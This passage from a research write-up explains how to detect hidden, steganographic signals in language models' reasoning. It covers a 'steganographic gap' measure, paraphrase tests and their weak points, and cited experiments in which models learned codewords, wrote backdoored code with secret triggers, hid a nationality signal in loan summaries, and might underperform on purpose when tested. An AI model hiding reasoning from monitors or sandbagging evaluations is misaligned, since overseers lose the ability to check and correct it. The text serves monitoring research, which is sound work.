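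Whether a model hides signals in fluent thoughts depends on its ability as well as its incentives. Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026), in *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard*, found that models readily learn to pass on hidden messages but seldom learn to carry out hidden step-by-step reasoning. Nobody has yet observed such reasoning in a production model.

### The steganographic gap

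Cachin's definition requires a known distribution of innocent text. In *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) argue that nobody has one for a language model's reasoning. Researchers would have to know which examples were innocent before they could collect them, and normal reasoning varies a lot between models. Anwar and colleagues instead propose comparing what two readers can do with the same text.

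One reader may know the code. The other is a trusted model of similar ability that does not. Let $U(y \mid x)$ be the best score a reader can get on some task without the thought and $U(y \mid x, z)$ the best score with it. The difference is the thought's usable information for that reader. Encrypting a text destroys none of its information in the mathematical sense, but it leaves very little that a reader without the key can use. The steganographic gap is

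$$\Delta = \big[U_{\text{in}}(y \mid x, z) - U_{\text{in}}(y \mid x)\big] - \big[U_{\text{out}}(y \mid x, z) - U_{\text{out}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

where "in" is the reader that may know the code and "out" is the trusted outsider. Dividing the gap by the first bracket gives the normalised gap, the share of the usable information that the outsider misses.

If the score is the log-probability of the target text, the first bracket is the average predictive reward relative to a no-thought baseline. In the detective story, "gdnr key key" gives 2.0 nats to the reader that trained with the policy. If it raises an outsider's probability of the true name only from 0.10 to 0.12, it gives the outsider 0.18 nats, and the normalised gap is 91%. The plain clue about the key gives both readers 0.8 nats, so its gap is zero. If the choice between two versions of that clue gave the trained reader another 0.5 nats,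 the gap would be 38%, even though the sentence is perfect English.

### Tests of the gap

Current models have only early steganographic abilities, so Anwar and colleagues created the hidden signals themselves. The experiments therefore show whether the measure works, but not how often training on a predictive reward produces such signals.

The experiment used thoughts that Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct wrote for mathematics problems, general knowledge questions and a task that involves tracking a coin through a series of flips. The reader received the original text, and the outsider received a copy with some of the words enciphered. When both were the same model, the normalised gap rose smoothly from 0 with no words enciphered to 1 with all of them enciphered. With a 3-billion-parameter outsider, the gap was negative when few words were enciphered, because the thoughts helped the weaker model more.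 A weak outsider can therefore mask a real signal, so its abilities should match the reader's.

In another experiment, two models learned through reinforcement learning to use codewords in the coin task, one with two codewords and the other with four. A third model learned the task without codewords.

| Model whose thoughts were read | Outsider | Normalised gap |
|---|---|---|
| Four codewords | No codewords | 0.92 |
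| Four codewords | Two codewords | 0.29 |
| Two codewords | No codewords | 0.70 |
| No codewords | No codewords | 0.01 |

The outsider faced two unfamiliar codewords in each of the two middle rows, but the gap was more than twice as large in one row as in the other. Counting unfamiliar words would therefore be a poor substitute for measuring what an outsider can do with the text.

The most realistic hidden reasoning came from GPT-4.1, which the researchers trained on 2,000 to 6,000 examples of enciphered reasoning. The model had to write programs containing a backdoor triggered by a secret input, and the readers had to recover the secret from its reasoning. The gap grew with more training for every outsider tested, but it was smaller for outsiders based on GPT-4.1 than for those based on GPT-5. Anwar and colleagues suggest that models from the same family may share patterns that help them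 decode each other's reasoning, or that the newer models' stricter safeguards interfered with decoding. If the first explanation is right, testing with an outsider from the same family would make the thoughts seem easier for a person to read than they are.

The result also depends on the question the readers have to answer. In one set of enciphered thoughts where the numbers remained readable, the gap was near zero when the readers had to predict the answer to the problem, but large when they had to tell whether the thought mentioned being tested. A small gap on the target text is good evidence about signals that the predictive reward encourages, since that reward rises only when the thought helps predict the target, but it is weak evidence about anything else in the thought.

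When the researchers made the outsider reason for longer about thoughts with two codewords, the gap shrank and the outsider more often worked out what the codewords meant. A gap therefore measures secrecy from a particular reader doing a particular amount of reasoning.

### A signal that any model can read

A zero gap doesn't guarantee that a person would notice the signal. Anwar and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to summarise loan applications and then predict the decision from the summary. In the biased training data, the applicant's nationality determined the decision, but the model lost reward for mentioning it. The trained model reached about 90% accuracy, while the legitimate rule of comparing income with expenses gives only 70%.

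The summaries evidently conveyed information about the decision, but not in a code that only the trained model could read. With the summary, the trained model and the untrained outsider each predicted 88% of decisions correctly. The outsider gained more from the summary, so the normalised gap was −1.00.

This is not steganography by the paper's definition, because any capable model can use the signal. But a person reading the summary for its stated content might still miss it, so measuring the steganographic gap is not enough to test whether people can read the thoughts. A study with human readers as the outsiders would come closer, though it would be slow and expensive.

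Anwar and colleagues saw only a public signal, but it might have become private with more training. In the earlier experiment that theirs follows, the model first used a public code, then switched to a private one after many more steps of reinforcement learning.

### Practical limits of the gap

The definition requires the best score each reader could get, but researchers can only estimate this by prompting the models. If they underestimate the outsider's score, ordinary text will look steganographic. If they underestimate the score of the reader that knows the code, they will miss real signals. A model that recognised the test could also underperform on purpose.

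The test needs questions with known answers, which is easy with a predictive reward because the target text is the answer. Choosing a score is harder. Anwar and colleagues used accuracy because comparisons of log-probability between models are sensitive to style. Subtracting each model's no-thought score partly corrects for this, but one model might still gain more than another just because it is used to thoughts written in that style. Multiple-choice questions, such as picking the culprit from five named suspects, would reduce the effect of style.

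### Paraphrasing a thought and measuring the reward again

The paraphrase test needs no second reader. Another model rewrites the thought $z$ as $z'$ with the same meaning, and researchers measure the loss in reward:

$$L = \log p(y \mid x, z) - \log p(y \mid x, z')$$

A paraphraser unaware of the twenty wording choices will replace them with its own, so the 20 bits disappear while the clue about the key remains. If paraphrasing reduces the reader's performance only slightly, that suggests the reader relies mainly on meaning. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (2026) includes a measure like this, called paraphrasability, and applies it to models deliberately trained to have faults such as encoded reasoning.

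The size of the loss can overstate the value of the signal, because a paraphrase can mislead a reader that relies on the code. Suppose there are two suspects, and the signal raises the reader's probability for the right one from 50% to 90%, a gain of 0.59 nats. If the paraphraser picks a version at random, the reader will assign the right suspect 90% half the time and 10% the other half. The average loss is then 1.10 nats, nearly twice what the signal was worth.

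Paraphrasing can also damage thoughts that contain no hidden code. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026), GPT-5.1 judged whether paraphrases of 100 thoughts in each of three fields had kept the same reasoning steps. It accepted 98% in science, 93% in mathematics and 92% in logic, where subtle points sometimes got lost. If 8% of paraphrases of such thoughts lost all 0.8 nats of the clue about the key, the average reward would fall by 0.064 nats, which is almost the penalty for a hidden bit at β = 0.1.

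A good control is to paraphrase the starting model's thoughts too. If they lose as much reward as the trained policy's thoughts, the paraphraser probably causes the loss. A loss that grows during training is stronger evidence of hidden signals, but light rewrites of natural language autoencoders' texts did not become more harmful as training went on.

A small loss can also be misleading, because a code that relies on meaning can survive a paraphrase. So can a word used with a changed meaning, such as "punk" for "child", if the paraphraser keeps it. Anwar and colleagues also cite steganography methods designed to withstand paraphrasing.

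They raise further problems with a version of the test that Anthropic has used, in which researchers train one copy of a base model on the original thoughts and another on paraphrases, then compare the two. The copy trained on the originals may fail to learn a code that the original model uses, so researchers would miss the signal. Or the paraphrases may be harder to learn from for reasons unrelated to a hidden signal, which would create a false alarm. Measuring the reward directly on the original reader avoids both of these training problems, but not the problems with the paraphraser.

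Anwar and colleagues used the steganographic gap to train a better paraphraser. They rewarded a 3-billion-parameter model for reducing the gap on the thoughts with four codewords. They also penalised it when the original reader's answer changed, because a rewrite might reduce the gap by destroying information that this reader used. The resulting paraphraser nearly eliminated the gap by making the thoughts much more useful to the outsider. A paraphraser trained without the reward for reducing the gap did not. The method worked on a simple code in one artificial task, and it required one model that knew the code and another that did not.

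### Paraphrasing while the model thinks

Paraphrasing a finished thought tests only whether the reader depended on the original wording. The policy might also have depended on that wording to continue its reasoning. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) describes a stricter test, in which a paraphraser rewrites the thought after every step or every few steps, and the model must continue from the rewritten text. If performance and behaviour stay nearly the same, the model probably does not depend on illegible reasoning.

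Paraphrasing a model's thoughts gives more confidence that they carry no hidden signals if the paraphraser thoroughly removes anything without a clear interpretation. Even very strong paraphrasing does not rule out steganographic reasoning, although it could prevent subtle sabotage that would require incriminating thoughts. Paraphrasing can also moderately reduce the performance of a model that has not trained with it, so a drop in performance does not prove that the thoughts contained a hidden code. Training the model on paraphrased thoughts would help show whether a hidden code caused the drop.
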